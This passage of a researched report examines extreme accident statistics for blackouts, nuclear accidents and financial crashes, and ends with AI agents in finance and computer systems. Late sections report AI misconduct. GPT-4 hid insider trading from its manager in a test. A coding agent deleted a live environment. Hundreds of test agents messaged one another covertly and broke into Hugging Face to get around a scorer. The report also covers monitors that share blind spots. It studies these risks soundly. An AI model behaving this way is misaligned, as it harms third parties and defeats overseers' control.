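The scale σ reflects how far events typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ determines what happens to the very largest ones. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ and has no ceiling. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially, so there is still no ceiling, but enormous events are practically impossible. Only if ξ is negative does a ceiling exist:

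ceiling = u + σ / |ξ|

With a threshold of $100 million and a scale of $50 million, the ceiling is $300 million if ξ is −0.25, $600 million if it is −0.1 and $1.1 billion if it is −0.05. If ξ is +0.05, there is no ceiling.

The standard error of an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ) / √n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. With 100 events and an estimate of −0.1, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.28 to +0.08. The data would be compatible with a ceiling of about $280 million and also with no ceiling. Excluding zero would take more than 300 events, and few kinds of disaster have happened that often. Lowering the threshold adds events, but the theory holds only above a high threshold, and small accidents may have different causes from large ones.

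Even a precise positive estimate would show only that the data look like a power law up to the largest accident so far, and there could still be a ceiling above that size.

### Blackout sizes in North America

North America has unusually good blackout records because utilities must report large failures, such as those that cut off 50,000 customers for an hour. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) analysed the reports from 1984 to 2006 and found that blackout sizes followed a power law over a wide range. When size was measured by the power lost, the index was 0.98 ± 0.10 for the western grid and 0.82 for the eastern grid, though the power law fitted the eastern data poorly.

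With an index this low, averages are unreliable. The western grid had about five blackouts larger than 100 MW each year, and their mean size was roughly 1,500 MW. Carreras and colleagues calculated that the average for a single year would fall within 500 MW of that mean only 15 percent of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time.

They also estimated that western blackouts above 1,000 MW did nearly three times as much total harm as those between 100 and 1,000 MW, if harm is proportional to the power lost. If larger blackouts also last longer, as their main estimate assumed, the ratio is about twelve. But Hines, Apt and Talukdar, in *Large Blackouts in North America*, found no significant correlation between size and duration in the same national records, which favours the lower figure.

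Researchers disagree about why blackouts follow a power law. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) attributes it to two opposing pressures. Growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits, and upgrades after each blackout pull it back. The grid therefore stays close to the point where a small fault can grow to almost any size, which physicists call self-organised criticality. A sandpile behaves similarly, because each new grain may start a small or large avalanche. The statistics of 427 blackouts closely resembled those of a simulated sandpile, but different mechanisms can produce similar statistics.

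*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) offers a simpler explanation. City sizes follow a power law too. When a cascade splits a grid, at least one part has too little power, and the shortage there depends mostly on the largest city. Blackouts should therefore have about the same tail index as cities. In American data, Nesti and colleagues found an index of 1.37 for city populations and 1.31 for the number of customers who lost power. When they made the simulated cities much more equal in size, blackout sizes no longer followed a power law.

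Their model of the German grid did not produce a power law either. It has fewer than 600 nodes and a fixed set of cities, and they think the pattern needs a network of around 10,000 nodes. But at moderate load, nearly 98 percent of the simulated blackouts involved only one split in the grid, as their explanation predicts, whereas a sandpile-like cascade would have produced many small losses.

The match between 1.31 and 1.37 is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of the blackout index vary a good deal. Carreras and colleagues quote two earlier estimates for North America, one by Hines and colleagues and one by Aaron Clauset and colleagues. All the estimates below measure size by the number of customers who lost power.

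| Estimate | Smallest blackout included | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Carreras and colleagues | 90,000 customers | 0.82 |
| Nesti and colleagues | 140,000 customers | 1.31 |
| Clauset and colleagues | 230,000 customers | 1.3 |
| Hines and colleagues | 291,000 customers | 1.14 |

Only the index of 0.82 implies an infinite mean. The periods differ and the records have gaps, including nine months of 1998, so some variation is unsurprising. The threshold also matters. The estimates of 0.82 and 1.14 cover much the same years but start from very different minimum sizes.

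The two explanations have different practical consequences. If Nesti and colleagues are right, stronger lines make large blackouts less frequent but do not change the index, and the money may be better spent on local generators and batteries. Carreras and colleagues warn that some measures against small blackouts can eventually make large ones more likely.

### Where the power law must end

A blackout cannot be larger than the grid. Carreras and colleagues put the largest possible blackout in the western grid at about 150,000 MW, five times the record of 30,390 MW. Their fitted power law predicts about one blackout of at least the record size in 22 years, and there was one. The same power law, extended to the full size of the grid, predicts a total blackout about once in 110 years.

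That figure assumes that a cascade that could have gone further stops at the edge of the grid, after blacking out everything inside. Some theoretical models predict that cascades usually run out of overloaded equipment before then, which would make a total blackout much less likely. Carreras and colleagues point out that the records cannot show whether this is true, because neither the western nor the eastern grid has ever come close to a total blackout. When they added one imaginary total blackout to the western data, their main estimate of the harm from large blackouts rose almost fivefold.

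Hines and colleagues extrapolated the power law for the whole continent and estimated that the largest blackout in a century would be 186,000 MW. That is more than the western grid carries, so a single cascade of that size could happen only in the east.

The size of the grid limits how far a blackout can spread, but not how long it can last. Nesti and colleagues cite evidence that the frequency of extreme blackouts falls much faster with duration than with size. That evidence dates from 2009, so it does not include the blackout after Hurricane Maria in 2017, which left Puerto Ricans without power for months.

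### What nuclear accidents have cost

The cost of a nuclear accident has no limit as obvious as the edge of the grid is for a blackout. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents since 1946 at nuclear plants, fuel factories and related sites, and estimates the cost of each in dollars, counting every death as $6 million. Accidents costing more than $20 million now happen about once a year worldwide, and the costs of those since 1980 follow a power law with an index α of about 0.55. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounted for almost 60 percent of the total cost of all 174. It is normal for one accident to dominate when α is this low, because the largest typically accounts for about 1 − α of the total, or 45 percent here.

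Four nuclear accidents released far more radiation than the power law for smaller ones predicts: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island in the United States and Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. Sornette uses the term "dragon-kings" for extreme events that do not belong to the same distribution as the rest. These accidents may have grown so large because an accident becomes uncontrollable once enough safety systems have failed. If so, extrapolating from small accidents underestimates the size of large ones.

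The evidence for a separate regime is suggestive but thin. Only 15 releases were large enough to include in the test. A split this clear would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time for releases and about 10 percent of the time for costs. Large releases are also not always expensive. Three Mile Island released nearly as much radiation as Chernobyl by Wheatley and colleagues' measure, but it cost only $2.8 billion.

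In the version published in 2017, Wheatley and colleagues kept the index at 0.5 to 0.6 but used a much higher cost for Chernobyl. The University of Sussex lists it at $259 billion, compared with $32 billion in the 2015 draft. In this version, Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 accidents combined, and Fukushima's share of the total falls to about a third. Wheatley and colleagues had estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and they lengthened that period to 60 to 150 years.

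Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, had already found problems in an earlier version of the database. More than half of the accidents below $20 million were American, and every Asian accident was in India or Japan, which suggests that other countries reported less. American reports were also unusually frequent after Three Mile Island. The database listed Fukushima at $28 billion, a sixth of the later figure. Hofert and Wüthrich used 61 accidents above $20 million to estimate the index at 0.56 to 0.79, depending on the method. The highest estimate used only the 19 largest accidents and had a standard error of 0.19, so the true index could be above 1.

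Engineers usually estimate a nuclear plant's risk from its design, by listing the ways it could fail and calculating the probability of each. Hofert and Wüthrich cite such a study of the Mühleberg plant in Switzerland, which put the chance of an accident costing more than $10 billion at one in ten million per year. Worldwide, three accidents cost more than that between 1980 and 2014, in about 14,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,600 reactor-years. This rate is about 2,000 times the estimate for Mühleberg, which may have been safer than most plants but probably not by that much.

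According to Wheatley and colleagues, defenders of the engineering method explained this gap differently, saying that many such studies deliberately cover only failures that start inside the plant. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, Sornette and Ayoub (2022) calculated from a large database of near-accidents that external factors, which those studies leave out, account for 95 percent of the risk.

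### How the assumed ceiling sets the average

An index of 0.55 gives an infinite mean, so anyone who wants an average cost has to assume a ceiling. For a power law that starts at u and stops at a ceiling c, the mean is

mean = α / (1 − α) × (c^(1−α) − u^(1−α)) / (u^(−α) − c^(−α))

The table uses Wheatley and colleagues' index of 0.55 and minimum of $20 million. The last column shows how often accidents would exceed each ceiling if the power law continued without limit and one accident a year exceeded $20 million.

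| Assumed ceiling | Mean cost per accident | Without a ceiling, exceeded once in |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1.1 billion | 110 years |
| $1 trillion | $3.2 billion | 380 years |
| $10 trillion | $9.0 billion | 1,400 years |

The mean cost rises eightfold from the first row to the last, but the median stays at about $70 million. The increase comes entirely from accidents so rare that the record contains few or none of them.

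Past accidents rule out only the lowest maximum cost, which Fukushima and Chernobyl both exceeded. If the true maximum were $10 trillion, an accident costing more than $1 trillion would happen about once every 530 years. A century of data would probably include none, and would look much the same as if no accident could cost more than $1 trillion.

Physical and economic estimates are more useful for setting a limit on the size of accidents than more decades of accident data. Von Hippel and Schoeppner put the cost of a fire in a densely packed American fuel pool at about $2 trillion. If that were the largest possible loss, the mean would be $4.3 billion per accident. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that losses could reach tens of trillions of dollars if a city such as New York or Zurich became uninhabitable. With a limit of $20 trillion, the mean would be $12 billion. Insurers avoid the problem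 by capping what they will pay, which leaves governments and victims to bear the rest of the loss.

### Quantities that only look unlimited

Stopping a power law abruptly at a ceiling discards all the accidents that would have gone beyond it. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, developed a smoother method for quantities whose limit is so high that the data seem to have none. War deaths are an example, since a war cannot kill more people than there are. Taleb and Cirillo stretch the scale so that the ceiling moves to infinity:

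z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

Here y is the actual size of an event, L is the smallest size included and H is the ceiling. The formula barely changes the sizes of events far below the ceiling. If H is a world population of 8 billion and L is small, the formula converts a war's death toll of 10 million to 10.01 million, 4 billion to 5.5 billion, and 7.9 billion to 35 billion.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), a study of war deaths, fits a power law to the stretched values, which have no upper limit, and then converts the result back to actual deaths. This gives a finite average, which the paper calls the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data. The shadow mean was at least 1.5 times the average death toll of the wars in the sample. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics.

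For the nuclear example, with the same index and minimum, the method gives means of $1.8 billion, $5.1 billion and $14.4 billion for the three ceilings. These are about 60 percent higher than the figures in the table, because the method places accidents that would exceed the ceiling under an unlimited law just below it instead of leaving them out.

The method is an improvement when the ceiling is known, but it does not find the ceiling. For deaths, the world's population is a secure but very high ceiling. The cost of an accident has no equally secure ceiling, because it includes lost output that may continue for decades. The results still depend more on the choice of ceiling than on the choice of method.

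### Does complexity make a general collapse more likely?

All these calculations assume that the process behind the accidents stays the same. *The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) considers the possibility that it is getting worse because a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Manheim presents this as a possible case of Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns technologies that would devastate civilisation by default. In Manheim's version, many interacting failures could cause the collapse, even if no single invention is catastrophic by itself.

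Over an unlimited future, even a low yearly risk can add up to near-certainty. A constant chance of one in 1,000 per year adds up to 63 percent over 1,000 years and to more than 99.9 percent over 10,000. But if that chance halved every century, the total would never exceed about 18 percent. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether societies can keep reducing the risk as they add new connections and dependencies.

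Some of the accident record supports Manheim's concern. Software faults can now reach dozens of countries in a day, and larger synchronous grid areas allow larger cascades. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost of nuclear accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became much heavier. They link this to a wider pattern in which better safety systems prevent small failures but allow occasional larger ones. A less worrying explanation is that plants began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median without any change in safety. Chernobyl and Fukushima also account for much of the heavier tail.

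Other evidence is more reassuring. The number of nuclear accidents per reactor fell sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off. Rich countries have had fewer and milder collapses in output since 1945 than before. The blackouts in India and Iberia ended within a day, partly because the surrounding grids were still working. A general collapse would require failures to spread so widely that no region could help another, or to destroy what people need to recover by themselves, and no recorded accident has come close to doing either.

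This is only moderately reassuring, because Manheim's hypothesis concerns a level of technology that the world may not have reached. The hypothesis is also hard to test, because a general collapse might leave nobody to compile the statistics. We can therefore learn less from its absence from the record than from the absence of a smaller catastrophe. The record supports the narrower conclusion that failures can now reach more people, but that the harm they do has not risen steadily with their reach.

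### Why new technology makes old data a poor guide

A power law fitted to past accidents describes the systems in which those accidents happened. For example, the statistics of Indian blackouts before 2013 come from a time when the Southern grid could not fail in the same cascade as the rest of the country. Adding more years of such data makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it for the larger grid formed since then.

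Safety improvements make past accidents a less reliable guide to future ones. Three Mile Island led to control-room simulators and new emergency procedures, and Fukushima led to designs that can cool a reactor for longer without outside power. Some nuclear experts argue that the risk is unknowable because each accident happens to a slightly different kind of plant from the last. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with every changing industry and still find stable patterns. Their reply is convincing for the frequency of ordinary accidents, where there are dozens of cases to compare, but much less so for the largest accidents, since just two account for most of the total cost.

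A new technology has hardly any record to extrapolate from. Even fifty years without a catastrophe provide only weak reassurance. Ten years without one rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an annual probability above 26 percent, and three years rule out only a probability above 63 percent.

Having many copies in use makes up for a short history only if the copies fail independently. A thousand reactors of different designs running for a year provide roughly a thousand years of experience with faults inside a single reactor, but a million computers running the same program for a year provide only one year of experience with a fault that affects them all. Millions of computers had run Falcon without crashing before the faulty update of 19 July 2024.

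## Automated trading and AI agents in finance

AI agents have not managed money long enough to leave a useful record of accidents, but simpler programs have traded in financial markets for decades. Two of their accidents happened faster than people could react. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Neither accident did lasting damage to the wider economy. An accident involving AI agents could be much larger if many of them acted alike before central banks and regulators could respond.

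### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day because investors were worried about Greece's debt. At 14:32 New York time, a fund manager began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the program handling the sale aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken more than five hours.

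High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster because its target was 9 percent of volume. At 10,000 contracts a minute, it would sell 900 a minute. If traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, it would sell 1,800, even though no new buyers had arrived.

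By 14:45 the offers to buy these futures had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level, and the price had fallen by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. The fall spread to individual shares as traders sold in one market to match prices in the other. Many firms' systems then automatically stopped trading, which left some shares with no real buyers or sellers. A few sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

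At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise, although the selling program kept running for about six more minutes. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 15:00. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those just before the crash. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent at its lowest point but closed 3.2 percent lower.

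The large sale was probably not the only cause. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with manipulating the same futures that day by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its staff had installed new software on the servers that sent orders to exchanges, but missed one of the eight. The new software reused a setting that still switched on a function on that server that Knight had abandoned in 2003. This function was meant to send out orders until a counter showed that the customer's request was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005, so the function kept sending orders after the request was complete.

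When the market opened at 09:30, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff could not find the fault quickly, and they made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old function there too. By the time they stopped the orders, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

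Knight's capital limited how much it could lose, but did not stop the orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm had no automatic control comparing its positions with what it could afford. Outside investors put in $400 million a few days later to keep Knight in business, and it merged with a competitor the following year. A firm's capital and credit roughly limit how much its own mistake can cost, since other firms stop trading with one that cannot pay. But the limit is much higher for a large bank than for Knight, and it does not apply to an error that many firms make together.

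Limits on order size can stop a mistake earlier. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. An algorithm began selling the rest and had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order.

### How far agents have spread in finance

The programs at Knight and in the flash crash followed fixed rules. An AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal, such as earning the highest return, so its owner may not know in advance what it will do. Few financial firms seem to have given agents that much freedom. In a speech reported by the Brussels Times, Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment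 recommendations or trades. That figure is a share of firms, not of money, and it includes recommendations that a person may still have to approve, so it isn't a measure of how much trading is done by AI agents.

Other uses are more common. According to Lagarde, nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, but mostly with limited autonomy. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses of agents.

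The clearest sign of trouble so far is that large banks report AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts, and the banks cannot tell whether the customers have agreed. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described these reports in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. He did not name the banks or say how many incidents there had been, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). He also said that, as far as he knew, nobody was yet using generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale.

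Barr's warnings about markets and bank runs therefore describe scenarios. Concern about them is widespread, but the available measures also include other concerns about AI. CNA reports that 87 percent of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's November 2026 Financial Stability Report called AI a salient risk to the financial system. Their worries included cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if those companies earn less than investors expect.

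### What happens when similar programs sell together

EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr worries traders may come to rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data. If the models interpret a piece of news the same way, their users will try to sell at the same moment. The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board has given a similar warning.

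Simpler programs have already caused selling of this kind. In the 1980s many American funds bought "portfolio insurance", a strategy that limited their losses by selling more shares as prices fell. If funds with $75 billion of shares sell 2 percent of them for each 1 percent fall in the market, a 5 percent fall sets off $7.5 billion of sales, which push prices down further and set off more. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell by 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Portfolio insurance was one of several causes. The index took almost two years to regain its earlier peak, but the American economy did not go into recession.

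In 1987 regulators could at least learn what the selling rule was. With AI models, nobody may know that two funds will react alike until they do. But two firms can also give the same model different instructions and data, and one may buy what the other sells. The number of models on the market is therefore only a rough guide to how closely their users' trades will match.

Prices also recovered quickly in 2010 because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling. A fast crash would be harder to reverse if it followed real bad news, such as disappointing earnings from AI. Barr said the seven largest AI companies would probably owe more than $800 billion by the end of 2026 and had over $3 trillion in obligations outside their balance sheets, Infobae reports. He was less worried about direct losses, because debt still financed only a limited part of the boom. But hedge funds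 that had borrowed heavily might have to sell other assets too, according to TNOnline's *Fed*. Trading agents could then make the fall faster and deeper, though they would not have caused it.

### Experiments with AI traders

Barr warned in February 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might settle on "coordinated market manipulation", as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). Simulations give this some support. In 2025 the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji placed trading programs in a simulated market, where they received private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error which trades made the most money. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they earned more than traders should when they compete with each other.

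The programs did this in two ways. In some markets they learned to trade cautiously, and to return to aggressive trading if the price suggested that a rival had stopped being cautious. In others they all drew the same wrong lesson from a few bad results and gave up aggressive trading altogether. Higher profits for these traders mean worse prices for others, but that alone does not cause a crash. In the summer of 2026, Goldstein told central bankers about a more dangerous result, in which algorithms had coordinated on a manipulative path of prices, "creating bubbles leading to crashes" (The Star, *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*, 2026).

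Real markets may make such coordination harder. Programs of this type usually need very many rounds to learn, under fixed rules, and they coordinate less well in larger groups. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020 with simulated sellers of ordinary goods. Two sellers gained 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, but four sellers gained only 56 percent. Large financial markets have thousands of traders, although a handful of firms can dominate trading in a particular asset.

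Language models raise a different problem, because they can break rules they have been told about. In 2023 researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at a struggling firm. They put it under pressure to make money and gave it a tip about a secret merger, along with a reminder that its manager did not approve of insider trading. The model traded on the tip in about three-quarters of the runs, and usually hid the reason from its manager. The researchers designed the situation to encourage this behavior, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the figure is weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same. The result does suggest that a written instruction is a weak limit on an agent that can place orders.

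Other experiments suggest that AI could steady markets. Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated a well-known laboratory study of herding, using language models in place of people. Each participant received a private clue about an asset's value, saw what earlier participants had done, and chose whether to buy or sell. A herd forms when participants ignore their own clues and copy the others. People chose rationally about half the time, while the models did so roughly 60 to nearly 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. But the researchers could also get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit when copying was the most profitable choice.

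Fed Governor Lisa Cook said in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* (2025) that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. The experiments support her view but do not establish which effect would be larger. A model that resists copying other traders can still sell at the same time as its own copies if they all reach the same conclusion from the same news.

### How a shared model turns separate faults into one

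Lee later studied this problem with Nagaraj. Their preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), examines a "fleet" of agents built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that many companies adapt for their own use. Both work for the Federal Reserve System but do not write on its behalf.

The central result concerns the fleet's worst outcomes. If every agent has a 1 percent chance of making a harmful error each year, and a tenth of that risk comes from a fault in the shared model, then all the agents fail at once in one year out of 1,000, as Henan's small reservoirs did in the same storm. The table shows the average share of agents that fail in the worst 1 percent of years, a measure that banks call expected shortfall.

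| Number of agents | All faults independent | One-tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 percent | 14 percent |
| 10,000 | 1.3 percent | 11 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 percent | 11 percent |

An individual agent is equally risky in both columns. Adding agents makes the fleet safer if their faults are independent, but a shared fault keeps the fleet's risk above a certain level no matter how many agents are added. Nagaraj and Lee apply the same reasoning to a bad software update, the kind of fault that started the CrowdStrike outage.

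They then let the agents react to one another. If a is the share of agents that sell because of the news itself, and each extra percentage point of selling makes another m points follow, the total share s is

s = a + m × s, so s = a / (1 − m)

If 2 percent sell because of the news, the total is 4 percent when m is 0.5 and 20 percent when m is 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee point out that agents may follow one another more closely under stress. A small rise in m can then increase the total greatly, because the total grows without limit as m approaches 1. Dividing the agents into separate groups or using different models makes selling less likely to spread this way.

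The paper's strongest claim is that monitoring agents while they work cannot remove the risk of an irreversible disaster. Only measures taken beforehand can, such as limiting how many firms depend on one model or removing an agent's ability to take the most dangerous actions. But this conclusion follows largely from Nagaraj and Lee's assumptions that no review can intercept an irreversible action and that monitoring does not affect how often such actions arise. Those assumptions fit irreversible payments better than they fit most trading. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second trading pause helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

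The size of the shared risk is also unknown. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and say the main open problem is fitting the theory to real data. In the table, the floor would be about 2 percent instead of 11 if only a hundredth of each agent's risk were shared. Their work identifies what regulators would need to measure but cannot predict how large an accident would be.

### Could a bank run take minutes?

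On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion before it failed. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, who knew one another and could send money from their phones. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, which gave customers good reason to withdraw quickly.

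If the $42 billion was withdrawn over ten hours, about $70 million left the bank each minute. People still had to hear the news, decide to act and enter each transfer. In Barr's scenario, as Infobae describes it, customers' AI agents could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money at once, without waiting for instructions, so a run might develop within minutes. If the same amount had left in ten minutes, the outflow would have been sixty times as fast.

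The scenario depends on how much authority customers give their agents and how much banks let the agents do. Banks can cap the size of transfers, delay unusual ones or ask the customer to confirm them. Barr wants technical limits on what an agent can do, and wants banks to verify that the customer has agreed to each specific action. Such checks protect against fraud and would also slow a run. Agents could also make runs less likely by keeping each deposit below the insurance limit, so that their owners would have little to fear from a bank failure.

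Agents could also weaken banks slowly, without a panic. Suppose a bank pays 1 percent a year on $100 billion of deposits and earns 3.5 percent on the same amount of long-term loans. It earns $2.5 billion a year more than it pays depositors. If market interest rates rise and agents move the deposits unless the bank pays 4 percent, it loses $500 million a year instead. Many banks survive higher rates because customers are slow to move their savings. If agents moved savings quickly everywhere, many banks would be weakened for the same reason, and any one of them might then be vulnerable to a run.

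### Do the backstops work in minutes?

Automatic safeguards have become stronger since 2010. Trading in an American share now pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band for 15 seconds. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 stops the whole share market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. But pauses can also distort prices. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many prices missing, traders could not work out what some funds were worth, and the prices of those funds fell far below the value of the shares they held.

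Cancelling trades is less dependable. After the Knight accident, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, because cancelling takes away the gains of people who traded in good faith. It also doesn't help a firm that has already had to sell other assets to raise cash.

The responses that need human decisions have taken much longer.

| Response | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
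| Automatic pause in trading | Flash crash, 2010 | 13 minutes after the large sale began |
| Staff stop the software | Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes |
| Central bank promises to lend | Share crash of October 1987 | Next morning |
| Government guarantees all deposits | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Three days |
| Government buys shares in banks | After Lehman Brothers failed, 2008 | About six weeks |

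Central banks can lend without limit in their own currency, but usually only against collateral, which a bank has to pledge before it can borrow. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged too little to the Fed in advance and could not transfer more in time. The Fed and the Treasury announced their measures on a Sunday evening, after a weekend when customers could do little. If AI agents started a run on a weekday, or through instant payment systems that never close, the authorities would not have that pause. Banks could prepare by pledging enough assets beforehand to cover most of their uninsured deposits.

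Officials may still be able to protect the economy even if they act too late to save one bank. Most of the harm from the 2008 crisis built up over months and years. In 1987 the Fed acted only after the worst day on record for American shares, and no recession followed. The fastest accidents would therefore do the most damage if many firms could no longer pay one another by the time officials met, or if a second wave of selling started before anyone understood the first.

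Regulators have mostly responded with advice. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation report. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) summarises its 12 practices, which cover matters such as board oversight, the choice of models and human supervision. The Financial Stability Board has since finalised the practices, but they are not binding. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech also given in June, Breeden (2026) urges central banks themselves to adapt fast and cooperate internationally.

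People cannot check every action of agents that work at this speed. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review shaped the board's advice on oversight. An automatic monitor could react within seconds, as the pause in Chicago did. But Nagaraj and Lee find that detection has a floor like the one in the table, because monitors can also share blind spots. A bank that uses one copy of a model to check another may miss the fault that makes all the copies sell.

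## AI agents in computer networks and power grids

Companies seem to give AI agents more freedom in their computer systems than in financial markets. In December 2025 an Amazon service was down for 13 hours after an AI coding agent reportedly deleted the environment the service ran in. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Both accidents did modest damage, but they are some of the first real evidence of how agents might weaken the limits on how large accidents can become. There is much less evidence from power grids, where AI mostly advises human operators. So far, AI has affected grids mainly through the electricity data centres use.

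### The outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let a coding agent called Kiro change a customer-facing system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, in a statement to The Decoder (*AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China.

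The two accounts are compatible. The engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been, and the agent used them to delete something that people needed. Such changes normally required a second person's approval, but according to The Decoder, the engineers did not need it in this case. Amazon has since made that review mandatory for changes to live systems.

Smaller firms and individuals have had similar accidents. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website and years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent Claude Code to delete the real system instead of some duplicates. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Nolan also reports that an internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before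 a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had trained the research model to be very persistent and did not intend to release it. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet.

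*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is the most detailed outside account (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible and began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

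The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked another company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had found the answers to their tasks within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and were trying to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include one.

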